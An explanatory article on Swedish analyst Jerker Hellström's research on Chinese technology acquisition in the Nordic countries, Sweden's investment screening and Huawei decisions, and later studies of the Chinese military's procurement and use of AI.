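# Jerker Hellström's analyses of China and what they say about AI

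## Who Jerker Hellström is and what he has published

Jerker Hellström is a Swedish analyst of Chinese foreign and security policy. A former Reuters correspondent in China, he joined the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) in 2008 and had left by June 2020. FOI is a government agency that does research for the defence ministry and other clients. His early reports there covered China's role in Africa and in United Nations peacekeeping. Later ones covered what China wants from the Nordic countries and what Chinese purchases of European companies mean for Europe's security. Both later topics involve China's access to foreign technology, so his work is indirectly relevant to Chinese artificial intelligence, though he has no known report on AI itself.

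### Career

This outline of Hellström's career comes from *Jerker Hellström*, a short profile that the Estonian defence think tank ICDS last updated on 29 May 2018. He reported for Reuters from China before 2008. In 2014–2015 he was deputy director at the Office for Strategic Analysis in the Swedish foreign ministry. By May 2018 he headed FOI's Asia and Middle East Programme.

He also belonged to a wider circle of Swedish China researchers. He spoke at the launch seminar of the Stockholm Belt and Road Observatory, named after Xi Jinping's programme of infrastructure and trade links between China and the rest of the world. The observatory started in early 2018 and later became the Stockholm Observatory for Global China, an independent network of nearly 40 experts. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs published the seminar as a podcast on 4 June 2018.

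By June 2020, Hellström was director of the Swedish Center for China Studies and no longer worked at FOI, according to the author's note in *Solving Sweden's China Puzzle* (2020), his essay on Swedish policy. He is the first author listed on a 2019 FOI report, so he probably left the agency that year or in the first half of 2020. No dated record of a later post has been found, so it would be a guess to call him the center's director today, six years later.

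The Swedish National China Centre, which the government and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs set up in 2021, is separate from Hellström's own center. He was already running his center when he wrote about the plans for the national one in his 2020 essay.

### FOI and its open sources

PreventionWeb, a United Nations site on disaster risk, describes FOI as an "assignment-based authority" under the Ministry of Defence that studies security policy, threats, crisis management, hazardous substances, IT security and sensors for customers. China is a small part of that work. *Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI)*, from the Government Offices of Sweden, summarises the agency's work as research, method and technology development, and inquiries for the "total defence", the Swedish term for military and civil defence together.

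The defence ministry has funded work on China by other FOI analysts in two ways. In its notice *Viktiga aspekter av Kinas innovationskraft missas*, FOI says that a report on Chinese innovation was funded from the agency's defence ministry appropriation, specifically the part for monitoring emerging technologies. The ministry also ordered a method for assessing Chinese military power, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI new framework for analyzing Chinese military*. It is unclear whether each of Hellström's reports was funded through a general grant for a field, as in the first case, or a specific commission, as in the second.

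The agency's published work on China rests largely on publicly available material. Even a 2019 report on espionage by Hellström's colleague Johan Englund used only open sources, according to Chinascope's *Swedish Defense Research Agency Suspects Beijing of Cyber Espionage Activities*. Hellström used a slightly broader method for his study of the Nordic countries. He read official statements, academic papers and think-tank reports, and in the autumn of 2013 he interviewed Chinese diplomats as well as Nordic officials and scholars, according to the summary of his *China's Political Priorities in the Nordic Countries* (2016).

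FOI gives no reason for this practice in the reports mentioned here, but it probably wants ministries, companies and universities to use its findings, so it has to publish them, and it cannot publish secrets. It also has to satisfy academic readers. Swedish China researchers, including government agencies that publish open research, took an FOI report on China's future as the starting point for a meeting on 17 September 2025, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Dialogue among Swedish research organisations on China* (2026).

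Company registers, annual reports and press coverage can show that a Chinese firm bought a Swedish one, roughly when, and in which industry. They seldom show what happened to the technology afterwards, and they contain even less about military use. Readers can check an open-source report line by line, which they can't do with an intelligence assessment, but a technology transfer may have taken place even if the report contains no evidence of it.

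### The China reports in order

Most of his known FOI titles appear in one of two lists. Asia WWW Monitor's *Asia Security Studies Programme* (2010), a copy of the programme's web page from April 2010, lists the early reports. The later ones are in Stockholm Observatory for Global China's *Publications*, a selection of work by the network's members.

| Year | FOI report | Co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
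| 2009 | *China's Emerging Role in Africa: a Strategic Overview* | None listed | China's growing presence in Africa |
| 2009 | *Blue Berets Under the Red Flag* | None listed | China in the UN peacekeeping system |
| 2010 | *The EU Arms Embargo on China: a Swedish Perspective* | None listed | The European ban on arms sales to China |
| 2014 | *Sounding boards and door-openers* | None listed | China's political priorities in the five Nordic countries |
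| 2016 | *China's Acquisitions in Europe* | None listed | European perceptions of Chinese investment and its strategic implications |
| 2019 | *Kinesiska bolagsförvärv i Sverige* ("Chinese company acquisitions in Sweden") | Oscar Almén, Johan Englund | A survey of Swedish companies with Chinese buyers |

The Nordic report probably dates from 2014, although the Stockholm Observatory for Global China lists it under 2016. Hellström also wrote a four-page policy brief on the same study for the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, and the brief's summary gives 2014 for the FOI original and 2016 for the brief. The earlier date also fits the study better, since it covers 2007–2013 and he finished his interviews in 2013. The Observatory probably confused the report with the brief.

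His first three reports fit the programme he worked in. In 2010 its themes were nuclear policy, the development of armed forces, defence and foreign policy, terrorism, regional conflicts, interference by outside powers, economics and energy. Technology was not a separate theme. Earlier FOI work on China in the same list, by Ingolf Kiesow and Kristina Sandklef, is mostly about energy.

Of his early titles, the 2010 embargo report comes closest to his later interests. EU leaders announced the arms embargo in a political declaration in Madrid on 27 June 1989. *Sanctions against China*, published by the Government Offices of Sweden, explains that the EU never agreed on a detailed definition of "arms embargo", so each member state interprets the ban under its own laws. Because Sweden may refuse to sell what another member allows, there was a real subject to study from a "Swedish perspective".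 An arms embargo also leaves open the much larger trade in civilian technology that an army can use.

From 2014 onwards, his work focuses mainly on that second channel. In the Nordic study, acquiring technology and know-how is one of the four Chinese priorities. The 2019 survey counted some 65 Swedish companies that Chinese buyers had bought since 2002, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Chinese investments Europe under threat*. His 2020 essay, written after he left FOI, is about how Sweden arrived at a China policy.

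Some related work is easy to credit to Hellström by mistake. Englund alone wrote the 2019 report on industrial cyber espionage, and Frida Edvardsson Lampinen and Anders Schröder wrote the study of Chinese innovation. In 2023, FOI published a new survey of Chinese investments in Sweden, which the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Sverige och Kina i återblick 2023* (2023) uses as a source. The new survey's title closely resembles that of the 2019 survey, but there is no evidence that Hellström worked on it.

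None of Hellström's listed titles is about AI. The 2020 essay does not mention AI either, although it touches on semiconductors, 5G networks and industrial espionage. A search found no report by him on AI, but one may exist. The Observatory's list is a selection, the copy of FOI's page stops in April 2010, and he may well have written more than six reports in about a decade at the agency. Timing partly explains the absence of AI, since five of the six listed reports came out before July 2017, when China adopted its first national AI strategy.

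### Five terms from Chinese technology policy

A reader needs a few terms to connect Hellström's subject with AI. They come from Chinese policy documents and export-control law.

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Image-recognition software that finds scratches on car doors can, with other training data, find vehicles in drone footage. EU export law treats software and technical knowledge as dual-use items alongside physical goods, so a licence may be necessary even when no physical goods cross a border. Brauner (2013), in *Beyond the Arms Embargo*, argued that Europe had remained a major source of high technology for China despite the embargo, through trade, investment and scientific cooperation. He explained that member states put their own economic interests first, and that Europeans did not generally see China as a threat because they had few direct security interests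 in the Asia-Pacific. Hellström began to study Chinese acquisitions in this political climate.

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian research, companies and technology serve the armed forces, and the reverse. The idea predates Xi Jinping, but he made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 the Communist Party created a central commission, chaired by Xi, to carry it out. In practice, it means opening military procurement to private firms, joint research between universities and the defence industry, and common technical standards. European sellers can therefore rely less on a buyer's civilian status to judge where their technology will end up. The policy shows what the leadership wants, but whether a particular Chinese company complies and passes on what it buys needs separate evidence. In the only passage of his essay that uses the term, Hellström notes that the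 Swedish Government's *Approach to matters relating to China* (2019) includes military-civil fusion among the risks of cooperating with China on innovation.

Made in China 2025 is an industrial plan from 2015 that names ten advanced sectors in which China wants to lead. *The Manifestation of Chinese Strategies Into Offensive Cyberspace Operations Targeting Sweden* says that Premier Li Keqiang launched it. The sectors include information technology, robotics and machine tools, aerospace, new-energy vehicles, new materials and medical devices. The planners also wanted China to make 70 percent of its core components and basic materials at home by 2025. AI is not one of the ten sectors, though "smart manufacturing" is a theme throughout the plan.

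The plan matters for the study of acquisitions because buying a foreign company is one way to fill a gap on such a list. *Chinese Investment in Europe*, a 2017 think-tank report, predicted that plans of this kind would increasingly steer overseas investment towards the industries Beijing had picked. In 2016, high technology already made up 24 percent of the value of China's foreign mergers and acquisitions, the largest share, ahead of energy and materials at 20 percent. The figures don't distinguish purchases that officials encouraged from those that companies would have made anyway for commercial reasons, and in most deals both motives may be present.

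The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set out three stages for China, which was to keep pace with the world's leading countries in AI by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The targets for the last stage include a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year and related industries worth more than 10 trillion. Military-civil fusion in AI is among the plan's main tasks, so the link between civilian AI and the armed forces is official policy.

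In *China's technological development*, Sinkkonen (2025) calls Chinese technology policy "state-guided", meaning that the government directs resources towards strategic sectors but leaves some room for free innovation. A plan like this one therefore does not work as a set of orders to each company. She credits the state-guided model with China's lead in electric vehicles, batteries and the number of AI patents. She finds that political control over business and research has grown since the authorities moved against the big technology firms in the early 2020s, while private firms have taken on a larger role in strategic sectors.

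China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use the term "intelligentized warfare" for future war in which AI is built into weapons, intelligence and command. It is the third step in a Chinese account of how armies modernise. Mechanised forces have engines and armour. "Informatized" forces add sensors, precision weapons and networks, so that units share one picture of the battlefield. In the third step, algorithms help interpret that picture, propose or make decisions, and steer unmanned systems, and the side that decides faster should win. In its July 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government still described intelligent warfare as on the horizon and the present as a shift towards informatized warfare. The term thus began as the name of a theory and an ambition, and its use in a Chinese text is weak evidence of what the PLA can do.

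## His research on Chinese technology acquisition and Swedish security

### What China wanted from the Nordic countries

In his study of the five Nordic countries, Hellström concluded that Chinese policymakers had four priorities there in 2007–2013:

- using the region as a sounding board and door-opener
- acquiring technology and know-how
- promoting China's "core interests", Beijing's term for matters on which it refuses to compromise, such as Taiwan and Tibet
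- improving people's perceptions of China

Hellström assumed that the Nordic countries seldom come up in Chinese foreign policy. They were still useful to Beijing because they had unusual expertise, welcomed more contact and had a reputation for being easy to deal with.

Official statements and interviews with diplomats are good evidence of China's declared aims, and the Nordic officials Hellström met could tell him how those aims came across in practice. But these sources can't be used to measure how much technology China obtained. A Chinese diplomat will talk about research cooperation but has good reason not to mention a military customer. Finding out what Chinese companies had acquired required counting their purchases.

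### The 65 companies

In a 2019 FOI survey, Hellström, Oscar Almén and Johan Englund found that Chinese buyers had taken control of 51 Swedish companies since 2002 and bought minority stakes in another 14, according to ScandAsia's *China has major economic interests in Sweden but trade is not unproblematic*. Most of the deals came after 2014. The companies had around 60,000 employees, some 40,000 of them in western Sweden, mainly because the Chinese carmaker Geely had invested in Volvo Cars and the truck-maker AB Volvo.

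An owner with control of a company can move its patents, engineers and production to China, while a minority shareholder may get little more than dividends and a vote. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada names Spotify among the companies that Chinese owners bought, but the Chinese internet company Tencent only ever held a minority of Spotify's shares.

Accounts of the survey differ on dates. *How China Is Buying Up the West's High-Tech Sector* (Braw, 2020) gives the same 51 and 14, adds about 100 subsidiaries, and places all of them between 2014 and 2019. That is probably a mistake, since Geely bought Volvo Cars in 2010. Hellström's essay puts the peak in 2016, whereas ScandAsia puts it in 2017. Hellström co-wrote the survey, so 2016 is more likely to be its finding, unless the two years refer to different measures.

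None of these accounts breaks the 65 companies down by sector, but *Kinesiska investeringar i Sverige* (Bohman and Nymalm, 2020) breaks down the value of Chinese investment, using data from the research firm Rhodium Group. Sweden received 6.5 billion euros between 2000 and 2018, equal to about 1.4 percent of its 2018 GDP. Only six other EU countries had a higher share. The car industry received 74 percent of the money. The other sizeable sectors were entertainment, energy, basic materials and information technology.

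Geely reportedly paid about 3.25 billion euros for its stake in AB Volvo in 2018, which is half the nineteen-year total in those figures. A small chip company barely affects such a total, even if its technology matters more to an army than trucks do. FOI's count of companies is therefore more useful for a security question than a ranking by value, provided that readers can see what each company makes.

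### Did the buyers follow a plan?

According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, the FOI researchers connected the purchases with Chinese industrial policies for acquiring technology. The most likely such policy is Made in China 2025, which lists ten priority sectors. But a purchase in one of those sectors does not prove that the state directed it. The list includes new-energy vehicles, for example, but Geely bought Volvo Cars five years before the plan existed. Bohman and Nymalm note that two large deals in 2017 were for a cinema chain and a paper manufacturer. Neither business fits any of the ten sectors.

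Larger samples do suggest that the plan had an effect. Researchers traced the ownership of 161,773 companies in 159 countries, following chains of holding companies through tax havens to the original investor. According to the Financial Times' *Inside China's massive $3tn overseas acquisition spree*, they found that Chinese investors concentrated on knowledge-intensive industries, and more so after the plan came out. A shift across thousands of companies is good evidence that policy influenced investment in general, but it doesn't show why a particular buyer chose a particular Swedish firm.

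Ownership data are also inconclusive. Bohman and Nymalm attribute 72 percent of the investment to private companies and 28 percent to state-owned ones, counting a company as state-owned if state-linked actors hold more than a fifth of it. Johan Trouvé, head of the West Swedish Chamber of Commerce, told the Swedish press that it was a preconception to connect every Chinese company with the state. Klas Friberg, then head of the Swedish Security Service, replied in effect that private ownership offers little protection, because Chinese law lets the authorities demand information from any citizen or company. Both can be right, since most buyers may have had ordinary commercial motives and the state could still call on them later.

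*Multinational firms and productivity*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports that Swedish companies became more productive after buyers from Europe, North America or Japan acquired them, but that there was no significant effect after Chinese or Indian purchases. The Board suggests that the European, North American and Japanese buyers were more often looking for efficiency. The lack of a significant effect would fit the idea that Chinese buyers wanted technology for use elsewhere, but there may also have been too few Chinese deals to detect an effect.

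### Semiconductors, AI and hidden investors

The strongest evidence that the Chinese state directs acquisitions comes from semiconductors. Between 2015 and 2018, Chinese buyers acquired European firms in every part of the industry, from chip designs and tools to wafers and factories. An opinion article from PubAffairs Bruxelles treats this as a deliberate attempt to cover the whole supply chain, in line with Made in China 2025.

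In his essay, Hellström lists the sale of three Swedish semiconductor companies among controversial cases, but he does not name the companies or their buyers. Braw describes three cutting-edge start-ups sold in 2018 and writes that two of the buyers had links to the Chinese military. She does not specify the links, which could be anything from a shared investor to a supply contract.

Silex Microsystems may be one of Hellström's three. The news digest Enterprise, summarising a Financial Times investigation by Emily Feng, describes the company's sale as a highly intentional move by Beijing to obtain its expertise. Silex makes micro-electromechanical systems, which are tiny mechanical parts on silicon that can, for example, sense motion or pressure. Manufacturers put them in phones, medical devices and self-driving cars. State-controlled funding is stronger evidence that the state directed a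 purchase than a match with a list of sectors is, though a state fund can also invest for profit.

The connection with AI is indirect, because sensors like these can supply an AI system with data but do not do the computation needed to train or run a large model. None of the published accounts of the FOI survey mentions an AI company among the 65.

Even a complete list of purchases would probably understate Chinese interest in AI, because AI start-ups are often too young for anyone to buy outright. Braw describes events in Cambridge and Oxford where start-ups pitched to Chinese venture-capital firms, and the material for one session listed AI among the investors' favourite fields. Chinese investors can also join a Western fund as limited partners, who put in money that others manage. The fund does not have to disclose their names, so an analyst working from public records would not see them.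 Braw's examples are British and American, and it is unclear how common such investment was in Sweden.

### Espionage and the Kiruna antenna

Some technology leaves a country without any investment. Englund, Hellström's co-author on the survey, covered this in his own FOI report on industrial cyber espionage, published on 21 March 2019. According to Chinascope, he found that China used cyber espionage alongside legal methods such as buying companies, collaborating on research and hiring foreign experts. Sweden was particularly exposed because of its open, innovative economy and advanced manufacturing. If Englund is right that these methods serve the same strategic goals, a fall in the number of company purchases is poor evidence that less technology is reaching China.

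The satellite station at Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden, illustrates how hard it is to separate civilian from military use. Since 2016, RADI, a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has had an antenna at the Esrange Space Centre under an agreement with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. The antenna receives observations of weather and land conditions.

The Kiruna station is valuable because it is in the far north. Many observation satellites orbit from pole to pole while the Earth turns beneath them. A station near the equator has contact with such a satellite on only a few of its orbits, but one in the far north has contact on most of them, so it can receive pictures sooner. According to SVT's *Försvarsexpert*, pictures arrive at Kiruna about twice as fast as through other commercial receivers.

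John Rydqvist, a defence analyst at FOI, gave the warning in early 2019. He told SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, that the cooperation was inappropriate because the Chinese space programme is largely military and its civilian agencies ultimately answer to the armed forces. FOI said the data could help China observe nuclear missiles or naval bases. Elmer reported in *Swedish defence agency warns satellite station could be serving Chinese military* that the station might also serve as a reserve if China lost its military satellites in a war. Rydqvist and his colleague Lindström published their full report that spring.

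Stefan Gustafsson, strategic manager at the Swedish Space Corporation, rejected the criticism. He said the customer was a civilian institute studying environmental problems, and that anyone who wanted sensitive pictures could buy better ones on the commercial market. His second point addresses the concern about picture quality, but not the concerns about speed or what China could still use after losing other satellites. Rydqvist was describing a possible use, and FOI offered no evidence that the Chinese military had used the antenna. The same picture of a coastline can help a climate researcher or a naval planner, and FOI said nobody could determine which Chinese space activities were civilian and which were military.

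Hellström was not the source of this analysis. In his essay he gives the station half a sentence and credits the warning to "researchers".

### The 2020 essay on Sweden's China policy

Hellström based his essay on government documents, press coverage and his own interviews with officials. It contains little new evidence on technology transfer.

At Sweden's annual security conference in January 2019, a panellist complained that the country had no China strategy. Annika Söder, then state secretary for foreign affairs, answered from the audience that work on one was under way. One ambassador told Hellström they very much doubted it. Four weeks later the government promised a strategy in parliament, and on 2 October 2019 it published a 22-page paper on China.

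Besides military-civil fusion, the government listed four other concerns about innovation in that paper: poor protection of intellectual property, industrial espionage, poor protection of personal privacy, and the Chinese emphasis on "the State's responsibility for internet security and control". Privacy and state control of the internet matter for AI too, because developers train many systems on personal data. Hellström quotes the list without making that connection. This is the closest he comes to the subject in any known article or interview.

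Most of the strong language in the essay comes from people Hellström cites, though a reader who skims it could easily take their statements for his own conclusions. Lars Fredén, the ambassador to Beijing from 2010 to 2016, said that Sweden combined advanced technology, often with direct military applications, with "limitless naïveté". The Security Service called Sweden "undoubtedly in the Chinese sphere of interest" for strategic investments and acquisitions. Ulf Kristersson, then leader of the opposition and later prime minister, wrote in 2018 that some of the world's most advanced internet companies now existed alongside its most advanced censorship.

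Hellström himself thought that Swedish naïveté might already have given way to a different attitude, and that no single government was to blame for the naïveté. He saw little damage to business, since Swedish exports to China grew by 7 percent in 2019 while diplomatic relations were close to a historic low. But he criticised the government for not saying how it would balance trade against human rights if they conflicted. He also observed that officials avoided naming China for fear of retaliation, and considered this vague fear one of the Communist Party's most efficient foreign policy tools.

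He thought Sweden was too small to act alone, so he wanted it to work through the EU and with like-minded democracies such as Canada, Australia and Japan. He also wanted better coordination between agencies, business and civil society, and he pointed to a shortage of officials who knew China well. He did not argue for or against excluding Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and he proposed no test for deciding which acquisitions to block.

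Hellström explains one case with more certainty than the evidence supports. In late 2017 a Chinese consortium proposed to build Scandinavia's largest port at Lysekil, on Sweden's west coast, and he writes that its consultants withdrew because of the controversy. Bohman and Nymalm say that we don't know why they withdrew or why the companies were originally interested in the port. They take the affair as a sign of how quickly suspicions about China can spread before anyone has examined the motives.

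### What Sweden did about Huawei and foreign investment

When the essay appeared, Sweden had not yet decided whether to allow Huawei in its new 5G networks. In November 2019, the Swedish parliament had changed the law to let the authorities attach national security conditions to radio licences and withdraw a licence if its use harmed Sweden's security. The telecoms regulator announced in February 2020 that there would be no outright ban, but every supplier would have to pass a stricter security review. Hellström noted that agencies would make the decision instead of politicians, partly on the basis of classified information. In October 2020, the regulator barred Huawei. The Diplomat described the Swedish ban in a headline as "among most forceful".

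Investment screening, meaning government review of foreign purchases, took longer. Sweden had required official permission for such purchases until 1992. The Swedish government was sceptical when the European Commission proposed a common framework in September 2017, but had come to support it by March 2018. Hellström writes that the government appointed an inquiry in August 2019 to comply with the proposal. However, the EU regulation, which applied from October 2020, did not oblige any country to screen investments, according to the inquiry's interim report (Statens offentliga utredningar, 2020).

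EU law also restricts the grounds for blocking an acquisition. A government that limits the free movement of capital for reasons of public security has to show a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The EU Court of Justice does not accept purely economic reasons, so Sweden could not block a purchase just to keep a promising technology company in Swedish hands. Officials can use surveys like FOI's to decide where to look, but they would need more evidence of a security risk than a buyer's nationality and an industry code.

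White & Case's *Foreign direct investment reviews 2021* (2021) describes how Parliament first added screening rules to the existing law on security-sensitive activities. The inquiry proposed a general screening system in November 2021. FOI supported the proposal in principle in its *Remissvar gällande betänkandet Granskning av utländska direktinvesteringar* (2022), but Hellström no longer worked there. The government conceded in its draft bill, *Ett granskningssystem för utländska direktinvesteringar till skydd för svenska säkerhetsintressen* (2023), that existing rules were too weak to prevent strategic purchases of companies whose technology matters to Swedish security.

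The new law took effect on 1 December 2023, more than four years after the FOI survey counted 65 companies. Investors must notify the Inspectorate of Strategic Products (ISP), which can forbid a deal. The law covers many ways of gaining influence over a company besides buying all of it, according to Business Sweden's *The Swedish Foreign Direct Investment Regime* (2026).

Heyman and Sjöholm (2026) report that ISP received just over 1,200 notifications in the first year and examined 24 of them in depth. It approved 11 of the 24 without conditions and four with conditions. Notifications rose from 1,261 in 2024 to 1,987 in 2025, according to ISP's *Utländska direktinvesteringar*. These totals cover investors of all nationalities, so they don't measure Chinese interest in Sweden.

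Tighter screening in rich countries has sharply reduced Chinese purchases of advanced chip companies, but Rhodium Group's *Derisking Energizes China's Greenfield Chipmaking Investments* finds that Chinese companies are expanding again in Northern Europe by building new facilities. A list of acquisitions like the one from 2019 would not include these projects.

The coordination problem that Hellström raised in 2020 has come up again with new factories. Putailai, a Chinese producer of battery materials, planned to invest in the northern municipality of Timrå but withdrew after a long Swedish review. According to the Swedish National China Centre's *The Putailai investment case* (2026), some national authorities were trying to attract Chinese capital while others treated it as a security threat, and local politicians had to reconcile the two positions.

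## What later studies show about Chinese military AI, state control and Europe

Hellström is not a named author of any of the 2025 and 2026 studies of Chinese AI. His involvement is uncertain only for FOI's *When the People's Republic turns 100*, an assessment of China's development and its relations with the United States towards 2050. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs gives the title without authors, and a search did not turn up their names. Hellström is unlikely to be among them, because he left FOI at least five years before the researchers' meeting about the study in September 2025.

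FOI still studies Hellström's old subjects. By that September, Oscar Almén, his co-author on the 2019 acquisitions survey, headed its Asia Programme, where seven of the eight researchers studied China. Their topics included technology transfer and China's innovation system.

### Civilian suppliers to the PLA

The PLA publishes some of its contract awards, which are the best public evidence of whether it acquires civilian AI. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. The three work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They searched for keywords, sorted the results with language models and checked a sample by hand. They define "AI-related" broadly, including virtual reality and logistics systems as well as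 drones and language models.

Altogether 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more and classified companies by whether they describe themselves as state-owned.

| Supplier | Contracts won | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned companies | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
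| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate from the study's totals and averages. On these figures, companies without declared state ownership won nearly half of the contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The big orders still go to the established defence groups, led by China Electronics Technology Group with 90 contracts.

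Universities and research institutes won about a quarter of the contracts. Almost half of those went to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities with old ties to the arms industry. Other universities and a few laboratories won the remaining 220 or so, about 14 percent of all contracts.

A company with "no declared state ownership" is not necessarily private. The most successful company in this category is iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that helped build police surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021, but the new owners included its own executives. McFaul and colleagues expect that many of the other companies also have indirect ties to the state.

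The sample also leaves out every secret contract. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. Purchases seem to be rising. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices in May–December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent).

Civilian AI reaches the PLA through many small contracts, but it is less clear that military-civil fusion is the reason. McFaul and colleagues leave the question open, and Sinkkonen judges that the strategy has had limited success overall. Companies may seek military contracts simply because they can bring subsidies, prestige and higher margins than civilian sales.

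The PLA is also quite open about what it wants from suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines the PLA's requests, which include face and gait recognition and tools for making and detecting deepfakes. The study suggests that the PLA writes such detailed requests to attract commercial companies that have not worked for it before.

More recent notices name well-known language models. In the US Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation on 20 November. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) reports that the committees found an October 2024 notice for models by the Beijing company Zhipu to run on a military office network. In January 2026, the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A notice of 10 July specified DeepSeek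 for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, and support for "intelligent attack".

The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek, and the notices do not show that DeepSeek or Alibaba cooperated. Both companies release models as open weights, so anyone, including the PLA, can download the trained models and run them on their own machines without the companies' help. In Zhipu's case, people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited the company's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees have "moderate confidence" that this indicates a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

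### What the PLA finds difficult about AI

A signed contract doesn't show that soldiers can use the product. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Wang, Lathrop and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND studied how Chinese military writers see this problem. They read more than 100 articles from 16 journals with PLA links, published between January 2024 and July 2025, along with press reports and statements by senior officers.

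Most of this literature is about the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA researchers want AI to help at every step, which is what "intelligentized warfare" means in practice. Two writers from an air-defence brigade describe a system, something like a dispatch service, that issues a live list of targets, compares the available weapons and assigns the strikes itself.

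The same writers see serious obstacles, and lack of data is a major one. An AI system needs many recorded examples to learn to recognise an enemy submarine or predict a pilot's manoeuvre, and the PLA has few. Underwater sensors are limited, and real recordings of complex air combat are scarce. Researchers propose collecting more data in varied conditions, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need fewer examples.

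The PLA has long complained of "five incapables" among its officers, who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. These officers now also have to know when to distrust a machine's recommendation. Some writers worry about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options the system offers. Others expect enemies to feed the system fake signals and maps, or to attack the computing centres and power plants it depends on.

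Wang and colleagues found many reports in PLA publications of units using AI in warehouses and supply, but only concepts for faster battlefield decisions and cooperating drones. The most concrete sign of progress they cite is a January 2026 state television report that a single operator could control more than 200 drones in tests by military researchers. Those tests don't show that an operator could do the same while an enemy jams the radio links.

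Journal articles are an imperfect guide to what an army does, as the RAND study acknowledges. Secrecy could hide working systems, and researchers who describe a problem may partly be arguing for money to solve it. The study is still a useful corrective to the contract data because it gives reasons why fighting power may not grow as fast as purchases.

### How FOI measures Chinese strength

FOI analysts Frida Edvardsson Lampinen and Anders Schröder reached a similar view from a different starting point. In their report on Chinese innovation, they argue that most comparisons between China and the West measure only inventiveness. Innovation also includes putting inventions to good use, which is harder to measure than the number of patents and academic papers.

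Schröder gave FOI a hypothetical military example. If the PLA acquired a cutting-edge AI system from Chinese researchers, rushed it into service without proper training and expected immediate results, it could create uncertainty and parallel systems and become less effective than before. PLA writers share his worry about training.

The agency's framework for assessing Chinese military power applies this thinking to the armed forces as a whole, covering doctrine, strategic goals and organisation as well as equipment. "It's not enough to count tanks," FOI researcher Christopher Weidacher Hsiung told Nordic Defence Sector. The FOI researchers conclude that China has quickly turned an underfunded force into a modern one, but that it lacks combat experience and has limited ability to work with other countries' armed forces. Almén wants the work to complement research in a field that Americans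 dominate. CSET and RAND are both American, and McFaul and colleagues address their recommendations to the US government, so European readers have reason to want a second view.

The two FOI studies are useful as a warning about how to interpret a number such as 2,857 contracts, but neither gives a score for Chinese military AI.

### European technology and research partners

Schröder also says that China still needs foreign partners, and that its aggressive pursuit of technology is causing Western countries to close their doors to takeovers and visiting researchers. It is much harder to establish how much European technology ends up in Chinese military AI than whether Chinese companies supply that AI.

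The Dutch defence ministry commissioned a study of the risk from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, and Datenna, a company that sells data about Chinese organisations. Datenna (2025) presented the study, *Protecting European AI-Related Innovations*, on 4 February. The think tank investigated which technologies make military AI possible. Datenna analysed Chinese industry and universities using open-source data about more than 45 million Chinese entities. Romansky, Teer and Plantenga used both sets of findings to recommend how European governments should control technology transfer to China.

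The research design suits the problem, because ownership and research records can show that a European laboratory's Chinese partner also works with the armed forces. Like FOI's company records, however, they do not show what happens to the technology afterwards. The published summaries describe a risk but give no case of European technology in a Chinese weapon. The research also ended on 14 April 2024, before the PLA notices that name DeepSeek and Zhipu.

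CSET's contract data make the risk more concrete. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, with which many European scientists work, was the most successful research institution in the sample. It and its affiliates won 92 contracts worth at least $19.8 million. One of its institutes took on a project to pick out magnetic anomaly signals, which navies use to find submarines. The academy is also the parent of the institute with the antenna at Kiruna, though this doesn't show that that institute did any of the military work.

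Checking a Chinese partner against US sanctions lists would not help a European university much. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of the research institutions and non-state companies in their sample are not under US sanctions. The university would have to look up the partner's contracts and projects itself, in Chinese.

Data may matter as much as technology. *Open by Design, Exposed by Default*, a September 2026 commentary by Maud Descamps for the Stockholm think tank ISDP, argues that collecting civilian data in peacetime becomes a military activity once data quality determines how well AI works. RAND's findings support this only in part. The PLA's known data shortages are in underwater sensing and air combat. Satellite images and seabed measurements might help fill them, but customer records from a European web shop won't.

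The American contribution to China's large language models is probably bigger than the European one. The House committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. Developers can extract them by asking a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Because nothing is bought, neither a survey of acquisitions nor an investment-screening law would catch this.

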